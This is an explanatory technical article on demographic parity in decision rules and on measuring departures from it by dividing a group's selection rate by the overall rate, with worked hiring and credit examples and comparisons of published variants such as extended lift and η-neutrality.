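# Demographic parity and the ratio of a group's selection rate to the overall rate

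## What demographic parity requires of a decision rule

Demographic parity is a criterion for judging whether decisions about people treat groups equally. It requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. If a bank approves 30% of the men who apply for a loan, it must also approve 30% of the women. The criterion can apply to any process that grants or refuses something to individuals, such as hiring, lending or university admission. Psychometricians worked on similar criteria for educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists took up the idea around 2010, as concern grew over discrimination by automated systems. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights now requires an equivalent comparison when it assesses profiling that selects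 people for closer investigation.

### Terms and notation

A decision rule is any procedure, human or automated, that turns information about a person into a decision. A hiring committee, a cut-off on a credit score and a trained machine learning model are all examples. X is the information the rule uses, and the separate items in it, such as income or postcode, are called features. The decision is Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which equals 1 when it is favourable and 0 when it is not. Y is the true outcome that the decision is meant to anticipate, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan.

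The sensitive attribute, A, is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that divides people into the groups being compared. It can also combine several characteristics, so that older women, for example, form their own group. A comparison can reveal disparities only between groups that A distinguishes.

The marginal probability P(Ŷ = 1) is the chance that a person drawn at random from the whole population receives the favourable decision. It equals the overall rate, p, which is the share of all people who receive that decision. The conditional probability P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), where the vertical bar means "given", is the same chance for a person drawn at random from group a. It equals the group's selection rate, p_a, which is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. The group share, π_a, is the fraction of the population that belongs to group a.

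A small example, which returns in later sections, puts numbers to these terms. An employer receives 1,000 applications and selects 300 people for interview.

| | Applicants | Group share | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 0.8 | 256 | 32% |
| Group B | 200 | 0.2 | 44 | 22% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1.0 | 300 | 30% |

The letter A alone always means the attribute, and "group A" is one of its two values here. The overall rate is the average of the groups' selection rates, weighted by their shares of the applicants: 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 22% = 30%. The unweighted average would be 27%. The overall rate is close to group A's rate because group A makes up most of the applicants.

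### Two forms of the requirement

For a yes-or-no decision, the literature states demographic parity in two ways. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compare the groups with each other. Extended to any number of groups, their condition is

Demographic parity requires a decision rule to select people from every group at the same rate. If Ŷ = 1 means that a person is selected, A is the person's group, and p_a is the selection rate of group a, then the rule must satisfy P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), or p_a = p_b, for every pair of groups a and b.

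Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, instead compare each group with the whole population:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1), or p_a = p, for every group a.

The two forms are equivalent, and the proof takes a line in each direction:

- If every group has the same rate c, then p = Σ π_a p_a = c Σ π_a = c, because the group shares add up to one.
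- If p_a = p and p_b = p, then p_a = p_b.

The two forms are equivalent only when parity is exact. When the rates differ, the two forms give different measures of the departure from parity. In the example, the groups' selection rates are 10 percentage points apart, while group A's rate is 2 points above the overall rate and group B's is 8 points below it. The ratio to the overall rate, p_a / p, is based on the second form.

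The same requirement can also be stated in terms of the make-up of the people selected. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) introduce it as the condition that the people who receive a given decision have the same demographic make-up as the population. Group a's share of the people selected is π_a p_a / p, which equals its group share π_a exactly when p_a = p. In the example, group B makes up 20% of the applicants but only 44 of the 300 people selected, or 14.7%. Bargh and colleagues prove the equivalence for two groups and note that a Dutch investigation into students' eligibility for government grants used this version. It is often more convenient for an outsider, who may know the composition of a workforce or a student body but not each group's selection rate.

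If the overall rate stays at 30%, parity requires the employer to select 240 people from group A and 60 from group B. The decision would change for 32 people, since 16 in group A would lose an interview place and 16 in group B would gain one. The employer could also reach parity by changing the total number selected. Selecting 20 more people from group B would bring both rates to 32%, and selecting 80 fewer from group A would bring both to 22%. Demographic parity allows any of these changes because it requires only that the two rates be equal, whatever their level, so an employer who rejects everyone also satisfies it.

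Exact parity can also be impossible because the number of people selected from each group must be whole. With groups of 800 and 200, the rates match exactly only if the employer selects four people from group A for each one from group B, so the total must be a multiple of five. An employer with 301 interviews to offer can't meet that condition. Partly for this reason, most working definitions include a tolerance, ε, which is how far from exact parity a test or constraint allows the rates to be. Dwork and colleagues included one in their formal definition, which lets two selection rates differ by at most ε for a yes-or-no decision. The example passes with a tolerance of 0.10 and fails with anything smaller.

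### What the criterion depends on and what it leaves out

Checking demographic parity requires only each person's group and the decision made about them. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness in machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that with two groups, three numbers are enough: the share of all people who are in the first group and selected, the corresponding share for the second group, and the first group's share of all people. For the 1,000 applicants, these are 0.256, 0.044 and 0.8. Two employers with the same three numbers get the same result, even if they differ in other ways.

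Demographic parity does not use the true outcome Y. This is a practical advantage because reliable records of true outcomes are often scarce, and Bargh and colleagues count it as a main reason for the criterion's popularity. A bank, for example, can always compute its selection rates, but it can observe whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

Demographic parity does not measure whether a decision rule selects the right people, so rules that satisfy it can differ widely in whom they select. The same paper describes a hypothetical mortgage lender with 8,000 applications: 6,000 from experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, of whom 200 would. Two rules that each preselect 1,800 experienced and 600 young applicants, or 30% of each group, both satisfy demographic parity exactly.

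| | Experienced workers: selected and would repay | Young workers: selected and would repay |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 600 of 1,800 | 60 of 600 |
| Second rule | 1,400 of 1,800 | 140 of 600 |

Under the first rule, the selected applicants repay no more often than their group as a whole, as would happen on average with a lottery. The second rule finds 70% of the good borrowers in each group. Demographic parity does not distinguish between the two rules because it leaves out Y. A rule that chose carefully in one group and at random in the other would also satisfy it, as long as the selection percentages matched. Whether this is a fatal defect depends on the arguments about fairness.

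Demographic parity also leaves out qualifications, because they belong to the features X, which do not appear in its definition. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of the decision, the true outcome and the sensitive attribute, and not on what the features mean or how the rule works. Demographic parity is oblivious in this sense, and it does not use the true outcome either.

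Selection rates therefore also don't show how a gap arose. A gap of 10 points might come from a manager who marks down applicants from group B out of spite, or from schooling that left fewer of them with the skills the job needs. *Classification* observes that both are cause for concern, but that the person deciding directly discriminates only in the first case. The standard illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, where men had a higher admission rate than women across the university as a whole. According to *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, a department-by-department analysis found bias against women in only four of 85 departments, and the department figures in general favoured women. Women had applied more often to departments that turned most applicants away. The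 university-wide disparity was real, but the overall rates could not show where it arose.

### Why leaving out the attribute does not secure parity

Withholding the sensitive attribute from a decision rule does not prevent the rule from favouring one group over another, because other features carry information about the group. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, calls the idea that this would work the folk theory of fair machine learning. Researchers usually call the approach fairness through "unawareness" or "blindness".

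Suppose the employer chooses among the 1,000 applicants using only the district where each one lives, and selects 40% of those from the north of the city and 20% of those from the south. Within each district, the selection rate is the same for both groups. But 480 of the 800 people in group A live in the north, compared with 20 of the 200 in group B, so the rule selects 32% of group A and 22% of group B.

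| | Northern applicants | Selected (40%) | Southern applicants | Selected (20%) | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 | 192 | 320 | 64 | 256 (32%) |
| Group B | 20 | 8 | 180 | 36 | 44 (22%) |

The employer never used group membership, yet the disparity is exactly the same as the original one. With these numbers, the gap between the groups' selection rates is always half the gap between the districts' rates. A rule that uses only district can therefore reach parity only by selecting at the same rate in both districts, which means district no longer affects selection.

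District is a crude stand-in that an employer could notice and remove. Removing such features is an established remedy for redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of color. It works less well against features that each reveal very little. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the text was written. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about sexual orientation on Facebook. Deleting the profile fields for sex and for interest in men or women would almost surely not conceal it, since an earlier study had found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends helped to predict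 his own.

This is called redundant encoding, because the remaining features contain the attribute in another form. It matters particularly for rules that a computer learns from past data. Training adjusts the rule to predict the recorded outcomes as accurately as possible. If group membership helps predict those outcomes but the attribute has been removed, a combination of other features that tracks membership will help almost as much, and the new rule may make essentially the same decisions as the old one. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing which features are responsible.

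Leaving out the attribute guarantees parity if the remaining features, taken together, are statistically independent of group membership. This means that knowing them never changes the probability that a person belongs to a given group, so any rule that uses only those features selects from every group at the same rate. Some methods transform the data until this holds. Others explicitly use the attribute, for example by setting a separate cut-off score for each group, which many people find objectionable in itself. Agarwal and colleagues propose a training method that uses group labels to fit the rule but does not need them to apply the rule to new people. With any of these methods, an organisation that never records group labels cannot check the result, because it cannot calculate its selection rates by group.

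### The names in use

"Statistical parity" and "equal acceptance rate" are synonyms for demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues also used "group fairness" interchangeably with statistical parity in 2011, but the phrase has since broadened. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online teaching text, applies it to every measure that compares a statistic across groups, including error rates. "Independence" is also broader, because it covers any output of a rule, including a numerical score. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) gives independence as the general definition and equal rates as the version for yes-or-no outputs.

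"Disparate impact" is the name most likely to mislead. In US discrimination law, it refers to practices that fall more heavily on one group, whatever their intent. Technical writers often use it to mean demographic parity, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the legal concept "statistical parity by another name", but the legal standard is looser than exact parity. Under the employment guidelines in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences can still count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count when the numbers are small. An employer who selected 32% of one group and 30% of another would violate exact parity, but agencies applying the four-fifths threshold would not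 usually treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. *Group Fairness Metrics* describes the criterion as only very loosely inspired by the law, and Fairlearn tries to avoid legal terms in its documentation.

The term "disparate treatment" causes similar trouble. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses it for the gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate, which is the second form of demographic parity written as a difference. Tang and colleagues explain that in law, disparate treatment concerns the procedure behind a decision, and disparate impact concerns its results. The district rule above produces such a gap without using anyone's group membership.

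Researchers have proposed dozens of other criteria, which *Classification* sorts into three families. Independence requires that the decision or score be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. Separation requires the same independence among people who share a true outcome. For a yes-or-no loan decision, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, and so must people who would not. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score or decision have the same chance of the true outcome regardless of group; *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) also lists it under the names predictive parity and calibration within groups. Only independence can be checked without records of the true outcome.

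## The ratio of a group's rate to the overall rate

A decision rule either satisfies demographic parity or violates it, but violations differ greatly in size. One way to measure the size is to divide a group's selection rate by the overall rate:

R_a = p_a / p = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / P(Ŷ = 1)

For the employer who interviews 300 of 1,000 applicants, group A's ratio is 32% / 30% = 1.067, and group B's is 22% / 30% = 0.733. Group A's selection rate is 6.7% higher than the overall rate, and group B's is 26.7% lower. These percentages are larger than the gaps of 2 and 8 percentage points because they are relative to the overall rate of 30%.

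Each group has its own ratio, and parity holds when all the ratios equal one. An employer that rejects everyone also satisfies parity, but the ratios are then undefined because the overall rate p is zero.

### The weighted average and the limits

Because p is the average of the selection rates weighted by group share, the average of the ratios with the same weights is always one:

Σ π_a R_a = (Σ π_a p_a) / p = p / p = 1

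In the example, the average of the ratios, weighted by group share, is 0.8 × 1.067 + 0.2 × 0.733 = 1. The ratios therefore can't all be above one or all below it. With two groups, the group shares and one ratio determine the other ratio, and if the two ratios differ, the smaller group's is further from one. Group A is four times the size of group B, so group B's ratio is four times as far from one (0.267 against 0.067). Someone who saw only group A's ratio of 1.067 could easily underestimate the disparity.

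The same identity limits how high a ratio can go. The terms π_a R_a are non-negative and add up to one, so none of them can exceed one, and R_a is therefore at most 1/π_a. A selection rate also can't exceed 100%, so R_a is at most 1/p. The smaller limit applies. For example, a group that makes up 90% of the population can't have a ratio above 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, even if it receives every favourable decision.

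There can also be a lower limit above zero. If the employer interviewed all 200 applicants from group B, 100 interviews would still go to group A, which would give group A a selection rate of 12.5% and a ratio of 0.417. With 300 interviews to offer, the possible values are:

| | Lowest possible ratio | Actual ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.417 | 1.067 | 1.25 |
| Group B | 0 | 0.733 | 3.33 |

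Group A's ratio is highest when the group gets all 300 interviews, and group B's is highest when all 200 of its members get one. A ratio of 1.2 would be close to the maximum for group A but a modest advantage for group B.

The overall rate also limits the difference between two groups' selection rates. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes the normalized difference, which adjusts for this limit by dividing the gap between the two rates by the largest gap possible at that overall rate. In the example, the largest possible gap is 37.5 percentage points, which occurs when group A gets every interview. The actual gap is 10 points, so the normalized difference is 10 / 37.5 = 0.267.

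This is also exactly how far group B's ratio falls below one. The two figures match because p − p_B = π_A (p_A − p_B). Dividing both sides by p gives

1 − R_B = (p_A − p_B) / (p / π_A)

and p / π_A is the largest possible gap whenever the favoured group has enough members to fill every place. In that common case, the disadvantaged group's ratio already includes Žliobaitė's adjustment.

### Representation among the people selected

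The ratio can also be calculated from the make-up of the people selected. By Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a decision given a group to the probability of a group given a decision,

R_a = P(Ŷ = 1, A = a) / [P(Ŷ = 1) P(A = a)] = P(A = a | Ŷ = 1) / P(A = a)

The last expression is the group's share of the people selected divided by its share of the applicants. For group B, that is 14.7% / 20%, which is again 0.733. A ratio of one therefore means proportional representation. The two calculations give the same number whether or not parity holds.

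An outsider who knows only these two shares can calculate the ratio but not the selection rates. Shares of 14.7% and 20% could come from an employer who interviews 30% of applicants or from one who interviews 3%.

The denominator must be the group's share of the people subject to the decision rule. Suppose group B makes up 30% of the city's residents but 20% of the applicants. Dividing group B's 14.7% share of the people selected by 30% gives 0.49, which reflects both the employer's decisions and the reasons people from group B applied at a lower rate. That figure may be worth knowing, but it is not R_B and doesn't measure the employer's departure from demographic parity.

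### Extended lift and α-protection

The ratio came into research on discrimination from data mining, the automated search for patterns in large sets of records. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini proposed a formal definition of a discriminatory pattern in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008). They set out the full method in a longer journal version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*. They aimed to search an organisation's past decisions for every situation in which a protected group had fared badly.

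The patterns are if-then statements, such as "if a person lives in New York City, then the bank rates that person a bad credit risk". Data miners call them classification rules, but they describe past decisions and are not decision rules themselves. A pattern's confidence is the share of matching records for which the statement is true. Extended lift, or elift, compares two patterns that differ only in whether they mention the protected group:

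elift = (confidence for the group within a context) / (confidence for everyone in that context)

The context is a set of other characteristics, such as living in New York. Ordinary lift, which has no context, was already a standard measure in data mining. It can measure, for example, how much more often people who buy milk and nappies buy beer than shoppers in general do. When the context includes everyone in the records, extended lift equals ordinary lift, which is a group's rate divided by the overall rate.

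Ruggieri and colleagues illustrate the measure with invented figures for New York. A bank rates 25% of all New Yorkers in its records as bad risks, and 75% of the black New Yorkers. The extended lift is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Because a bad-risk rating is unfavourable, a ratio above one indicates a disadvantage, whereas for a favourable decision a ratio below one does. The ratio cannot exceed 1/π_a, so it can be 3 only if black people make up at most a third of the New Yorkers in the records.

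An analyst chooses a threshold, α, to decide which patterns deserve attention. A pattern is α-protective if its extended lift is below α, and α-discriminatory otherwise. With α = 3, the New York pattern is discriminatory because its extended lift is exactly 3. The lecture slides *Discrimination Discovery* define a pattern as α-protective even if its extended lift equals α, but they contradict this definition by classifying the New York pattern as discriminatory at α = 3. The threshold is meant to separate lawful from unlawful differences, but its value cannot be derived from the mathematics.

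Contexts matter because a disparity can be confined to a small part of the data. A bank might approve women and men at similar rates overall while older women find it very hard to get car loans. Ruggieri and colleagues searched the German credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 account holders whom a bank had rated as good or bad risks. Even when they kept only patterns that fitted at least 1% of the records, they found 1.45 million that mentioned a protected group. Three of the patterns they report, including two that fitted fewer people, are:

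| Protected group | Context | Rated bad in the group | Rated bad in the context | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are not single | No known savings | 27% | 17.8% | 1.52 |
| Women over 52 who are not single | Buying a used car | 100% | 16.5% | 6.06 |
| People over 52 | Large savings, in their job for one to four years | 100% | 11% | 9 |

With α = 3, the first pattern is protective and the other two are discriminatory. In those two, the bank rated every member of the group a bad risk, so the extended lift is at its upper limit of 1/p. One lift is 9 and the other 6.06 only because bad ratings were rarer in the first of these contexts. The value of 9 is also based on only 18 account holders. The bank rated two of them as bad risks, both of whom were over 52.

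Ruggieri and colleagues also show how to find a minimum value for the ratio when the bank's records do not include race. In another invented example, the bank rates 95% of the people in one New York neighbourhood as bad risks, and census data show that 80% of its residents are black. Out of every 100 people there, 95 have a bad rating and 20 are not black, so at least 75 of the 80 black residents have a bad rating, which is about 94%. Dividing this by the city-wide rate of 25% gives a ratio of at least 3.7. The calculation assumes that the racial make-up in the census also holds for the people in the bank's records.

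### Limits that cover every group and both decisions

A yes-or-no decision gives each group two ratios, because the same comparison works for rejections. A group's rejection rate divided by the overall rejection rate is (1 − p_a) / (1 − p). In the interview example, the overall rejection rate is 70%, and the four ratios are:

| | Ratio for selection | Ratio for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.067 | 0.971 |
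| Group B | 0.733 | 1.114 |

The two ratios for a group fall on opposite sides of one, unless both equal one, but one can be much farther from it than the other. In an extreme case from the German credit data, the bank gave a good rating to 96.3% of people without a checking account who wanted to buy a used car, and to 84.6% of the women among them who were not single. The ratio for good ratings is 0.88, which looks like a moderate disadvantage. For bad ratings, the rates are 3.7% and 15.4%, and the ratio is 4.15.

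A limit on only one of the two ratios could therefore miss a large disparity in the other. Ruggieri and colleagues address this with strong α-protection, which requires the ratios for both decisions to be below α, so only the larger ratio needs to be tested.

Fukuchi, Sakuma and Kamishima (2013), in *Classification with Viewpoint Neutralization*, place a similar limit on every group at once. Their criterion, η-neutrality (η is the Greek letter eta), requires that

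P(Ŷ = y, A = a) / [P(Ŷ = y) P(A = a)] ≤ 1 + η

for every group a and every decision y. The left-hand side is the same ratio in the symmetrical form that appeared in the derivation from Bayes' rule. The largest of the four ratios in the interview example is 1.114, so the employer's rule satisfies the criterion for any η of at least 0.114. With η = 0, every ratio must equal one, which is statistical independence.

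Fukuchi and colleagues call the sensitive attribute a "viewpoint" and let a second model predict it from the other features. They had in mind cases like a website whose operator does not know users' sex but can infer it from their browsing. *Prediction with Model-Based Neutrality* (Fukuchi, Kamishima and Sakuma, 2015), a later version of the work, also applies the criterion to linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a category.

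Because η-neutrality depends on the largest ratio, it can give a different result from measures that average over all groups and decisions. The 2013 experiments show this on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether people have high or low incomes, with sex as the sensitive attribute. One of the methods tested penalises a model for the average dependence between its predictions and sex. As Fukuchi and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the average measure fell but the largest ratio rose, so the model appeared less fair by η-neutrality even as it appeared fairer by the average measure.

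The criterion has a weakness of its own when favourable decisions are rare. It limits only how far ratios can rise above one. A low selection ratio is caught indirectly, through the group's high rejection ratio, but that ratio hardly moves when almost everyone is rejected anyway. Suppose an employer selects 100 of 1,000 applicants:

| | Applicants | Selected | Ratio for selection | Ratio for rejection |
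|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 99 | 1.1 | 0.989 |
| Minority | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

No ratio exceeds 1.1, so the rule satisfies η-neutrality with η = 0.1. Yet the minority's selection rate is only a tenth of the overall rate. In general, the criterion allows a selection ratio as low as 1 − η(1 − p)/p, which falls quickly as p decreases.

A limit on distance from one in both directions avoids the problem. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, use such a limit in a method that alters training data before anyone fits a model to them. Their constraint is

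|P(Ŷ = y | A = a) / P_T(y) − 1| ≤ ε

for every group and both decisions, where P_T(y) is a target rate for decision y. The vertical bars mean that a ratio of 0.9 counts as just as far from parity as a ratio of 1.1. If the target is the overall rate, the minority's selection ratio of 0.1 in the last example is 0.9 away from one, so the rule fails with any tolerance below 0.9. The original interview example needs a tolerance of at least 0.267, because of group B's selection ratio. Calmon and colleagues also allow a different tolerance for each group and decision.

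A second version of the constraint compares every pair of groups. The version that compares each group with a target needs fewer comparisons, because their number grows in proportion to the number of groups, not its square. This matters when the groups are combinations of several characteristics. For example, two sexes and five ethnic categories make ten groups. Each decision then needs ten comparisons with a target, or 45 between pairs of groups.

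### The choice of denominator

R_a uses the decision rule's overall rate as its denominator, so the denominator changes whenever the rule does. The constraint from Calmon and colleagues can instead use a rate fixed in advance. In their experiments with this version, they used each outcome's rate in the original data.

The two denominators can lead to different conclusions about the same rule. Suppose the employer received the same mix of applicants the next year but interviewed only 240 of them, 192 from group A and 48 from group B. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 24%.

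| | Selection rate | Divided by the rule's own overall rate (24%) | Divided by the previous year's overall rate (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 24% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group B | 24% | 1 | 0.8 |

The rule satisfies demographic parity exactly, but it fails the fixed-target test with any tolerance below 0.2. With a fixed target, the weighted average of the ratios is the overall rate divided by the target, which may not equal one. The test therefore requires both that the groups have similar rates and that those rates stay close to the target.

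The second requirement can be useful. With a fixed target of 30% and a tolerance of 0.1, both selection rates must be between 27% and 33%, so the employer cannot reach parity by cutting group A's rate to 22%.

A historical target may reflect past discrimination. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that their choice could perpetuate bias in the original data, and they describe how to choose a fairer target as largely an open question. In the interview example, suppose the 30% target comes from a year in which the employer selected 32% of group A and 22% of group B, and the gap was due entirely to discrimination against group B. Selecting both groups at group A's rate would have produced an overall rate of 32%, so the discrimination lowered the target by 2 percentage points. The effect is much larger when the disadvantaged group is the majority. If group B made up 80% of the applicants, the same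 two selection rates would give a target of 24%, which is 8 points too low. Every group could then meet the target exactly while the employer kept selecting applicants at the old, lower rate.

Any denominator also depends on which population is counted. In the neighbourhood example, the bank gives a bad rating to at least 94% of black residents, which is at least 3.7 times the city-wide rate. But the rate for the whole neighbourhood is 95%. Relative to that rate, the ratio for black residents is between 0.99 and 1.05, which is close to parity. The comparison within the neighbourhood does not show the disparity because nearly everyone there receives the same bad rating.

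The same thing happens with the employer who selects by district. Both groups have a ratio of one within each district, but group B's ratio across the city is 0.733. An analyst who compares people only within a neighbourhood or district treats the difference between places as acceptable. This is sometimes justified. Calmon and colleagues suggest that an analyst might compare people with the same level of education when the outcome is income, and their constraint can use a separate target for each level. They caution that each segment must contain enough people for reliable conclusions.

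A group's selection rate can also be divided by the rate of one other group instead of the overall rate. This group-to-group ratio can single out quite different cases from the same records. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, ranked patterns in the German credit data by each kind of ratio and found that the two top-1,000 lists overlapped very little.

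### Differences in the numerator

Published definitions also differ in the group and the decision used in the numerator. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini usually calculate extended lift from the rate at which the protected group is refused a benefit. Žliobaitė attributes the measure to their 2008 paper but writes it as the selection rate of the unprotected group divided by the overall selection rate. In both versions, a value above one means the protected group is worse off, but the values differ.

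If group B is the protected group in the interview example, the same 1,000 decisions produce all of these figures:

| Source | What the measure compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ruggieri and colleagues, extended lift | Protected group's rejection rate with the overall rejection rate | 1.114 |
| Pedreschi and colleagues, extended chance | Protected group's selection rate with the overall selection rate | 0.733 |
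| Žliobaitė, elift ratio | Unprotected group's selection rate with the overall selection rate | 1.067 |
| Fukuchi and colleagues, smallest η | Largest of the four ratios with one | 0.114 |
| Calmon and colleagues, smallest ε | Ratio furthest from one with one, when the target is the overall rate | 0.267 |

R_B is the ratio for a favourable decision, which the 2012 study calls extended chance. A published "elift" of 1.1 is therefore hard to interpret without its definition. It could mean that the protected group is rejected 10% more often than people overall, or that the unprotected group is selected 10% more often. If someone calculated it from the protected group's selection rate, it means the protected group is better off.

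Žliobaitė also describes η-neutrality as the same measure as elift. The two use the same formula for a single group and decision, but η-neutrality limits the ratio for all groups and decisions together, so a single elift value is not enough to check it.

With two groups, every version of the ratio gives the same answer about which group is worse off, because a group with a rejection ratio above one must have a selection ratio below one. The versions don't always rank the same cases as most serious. When Pedreschi and colleagues ranked patterns by the ratio for refusals, the top 1,000 had values from 1.234 to 1.808. Ranking by the ratio for favourable decisions left out one of these patterns, which had a refusal ratio of 1.448. An investigator who used the second ranking and had time to examine only the highest-ranked cases could miss that pattern.

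## When a ratio of one means statistical independence

A decision and a sensitive attribute are statistically independent when knowing one never changes the probabilities of the other. Formally, the chance of a particular decision and a particular group occurring together must equal the product of their separate chances:

P(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ) P(A = a)

for every decision ŷ and every group a. In the example of the employer who interviews 300 of 1,000 applicants, 30% of the applicants get an interview and 80% belong to group A. Under independence, 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the applicants would both belong to group A and get an interview. The actual figure is 25.6%, so the decision depends on the group.

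The ratio R_a divides the group's selection rate by the overall rate, which here gives 25.6% / 24% = 1.067. But R_a covers only one group and one decision, while independence concerns every group and every decision. A ratio of one is therefore equivalent to independence in some situations and much weaker in others.

### The proof

Suppose that the decision and the attribute each have finitely many possible values, and that every value has a positive probability. Write R(ŷ, a) for the ratio that belongs to decision ŷ and group a:

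R(ŷ, a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) / P(Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) / [P(Ŷ = ŷ) P(A = a)]

R_a is R(1, a), the ratio for the favourable decision. The decision and the attribute are independent exactly when R(ŷ, a) = 1 for every decision and every group.

- If they are independent, the numerator of the last expression equals its denominator for every pair. The denominator is positive, so the ratio is one.
- If every ratio is one, multiplying both sides by the denominator gives the product formula for every pair, which is independence.

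*Fair Wasserstein Coresets* (2023) defines demographic parity as requiring the ratio to be close to one for each outcome in each group.

The proof divides by probabilities, so they must be positive. If an employer rejects everyone, both sides of the product formula are zero for the favourable decision, so the decision is independent of the group even though the selection ratio is undefined. The proof can skip any decision that never occurs, because the product formula automatically holds for it. In this example, that leaves only the ratio for rejection, which is 100% / 100% = 1 in every group.

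The proof also works only if the denominator is the rule's own overall rate. If the denominator is a fixed target instead, the equivalence holds in only one direction. When every group's rate equals the target for every decision, the groups' rates also equal each other, so the decision is independent of the group. But independence guarantees only that all groups have the same ratio to the target, which may not be one. For example, both groups had a ratio of 0.8 when the employer selected 24% of each against a target of 30%.

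### How many ratios to check

Nobody has to check every ratio, because the ratios constrain one another. For each decision, the average of the groups' ratios, weighted by group share, is one. For each group, the average across decisions is also one if the weights are the overall probabilities of the decisions, because the group's own probabilities add up to one:

Σ P(Ŷ = ŷ) R(ŷ, a) = Σ P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) = 1, summing over all decisions ŷ

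If all but one of the ratios in such an average equal one, the last must equal one too. With k groups and m possible decisions, checking (k − 1)(m − 1) ratios is therefore enough.

| Groups | Possible decisions | Ratios in total | Ratios to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

When a yes-or-no decision is made about two groups, a ratio of one for either group is enough to establish independence. With more than two groups, the ratio must be one for every group but one.

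Checking fewer can mislead. Suppose an employer receives 300 applications from each of three groups:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 90 | 30% | 1 |
| Group B | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.667 |
| Group C | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.333 |
| Everyone | 900 | 270 | 30% | 1 |

Group A's ratio is one, although group C's members are twice as likely as group B's to get an interview. The ratio compares group A with everyone, and the other two groups' rates average out to 30%, the same as group A's. In general, R_a = 1 means that group a has the same selection rate as all the people outside it taken together, even if selection rates differ among those people.

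A third possible decision creates the same kind of gap. Suppose a university admits, waitlists or rejects 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Admitted | Waitlisted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Group B | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Group A's ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 0.833 |
| Group B's ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 1.167 |

Admission rates are equal, so an analyst who looked only at admissions would find parity. But the chance of being waitlisted depends on the group. If the university later admits half of each group's waitlisted applicants, the final admission rates are 35% for group A and 25% for group B.

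*Set to Be Fair* (Cohen, Denis and Hebiri, 2025) extends the criterion to rules that give each person a set of labels instead of one, such as a careers website that suggests several occupations to the same user. Under the extended criterion, for each label, the share of people whose set includes it must be the same in every group as in the whole population.

This condition is weaker than independence of the whole set. Suppose the website can suggest law, nursing and teaching:

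| | Half of the group sees | The other half sees |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Law, nursing and teaching | Teaching only |
| Group B | Law and teaching | Nursing and teaching |

In both groups, half of the users see law, half see nursing and all see teaching, so every label's ratio is one. Users in both groups also see two suggestions on average. Yet no set of suggestions appears in both groups, so anyone who saw a user's suggestions could tell the user's group. The ratios would show this only if the analyst treated each possible set as a separate decision.

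### Several attributes at once

A decision can be independent of each of two attributes and still depend on their combination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a rule that selects only black men and white women from a population in which race and gender are independent and each is evenly split.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
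|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Black people, white people, men and women all have a selection rate of 50%, the same as the overall rate, so the ratio for each group is one. For combinations of race and sex, the ratios are 2 and 0, the most extreme values possible at that overall rate. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party.

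The problem lies in the choice of A, not in the proof. If A combined race and gender, it would have four values, and checking three of the four ratios would expose the rule. Parity across all combinations also guarantees parity on each attribute, because the rate for all women, for example, is an average of the rates for black women and white women. *Classification* notes that combining attributes does not address intersectionality, meaning the distinct forms of disadvantage that people in several protected categories can face.

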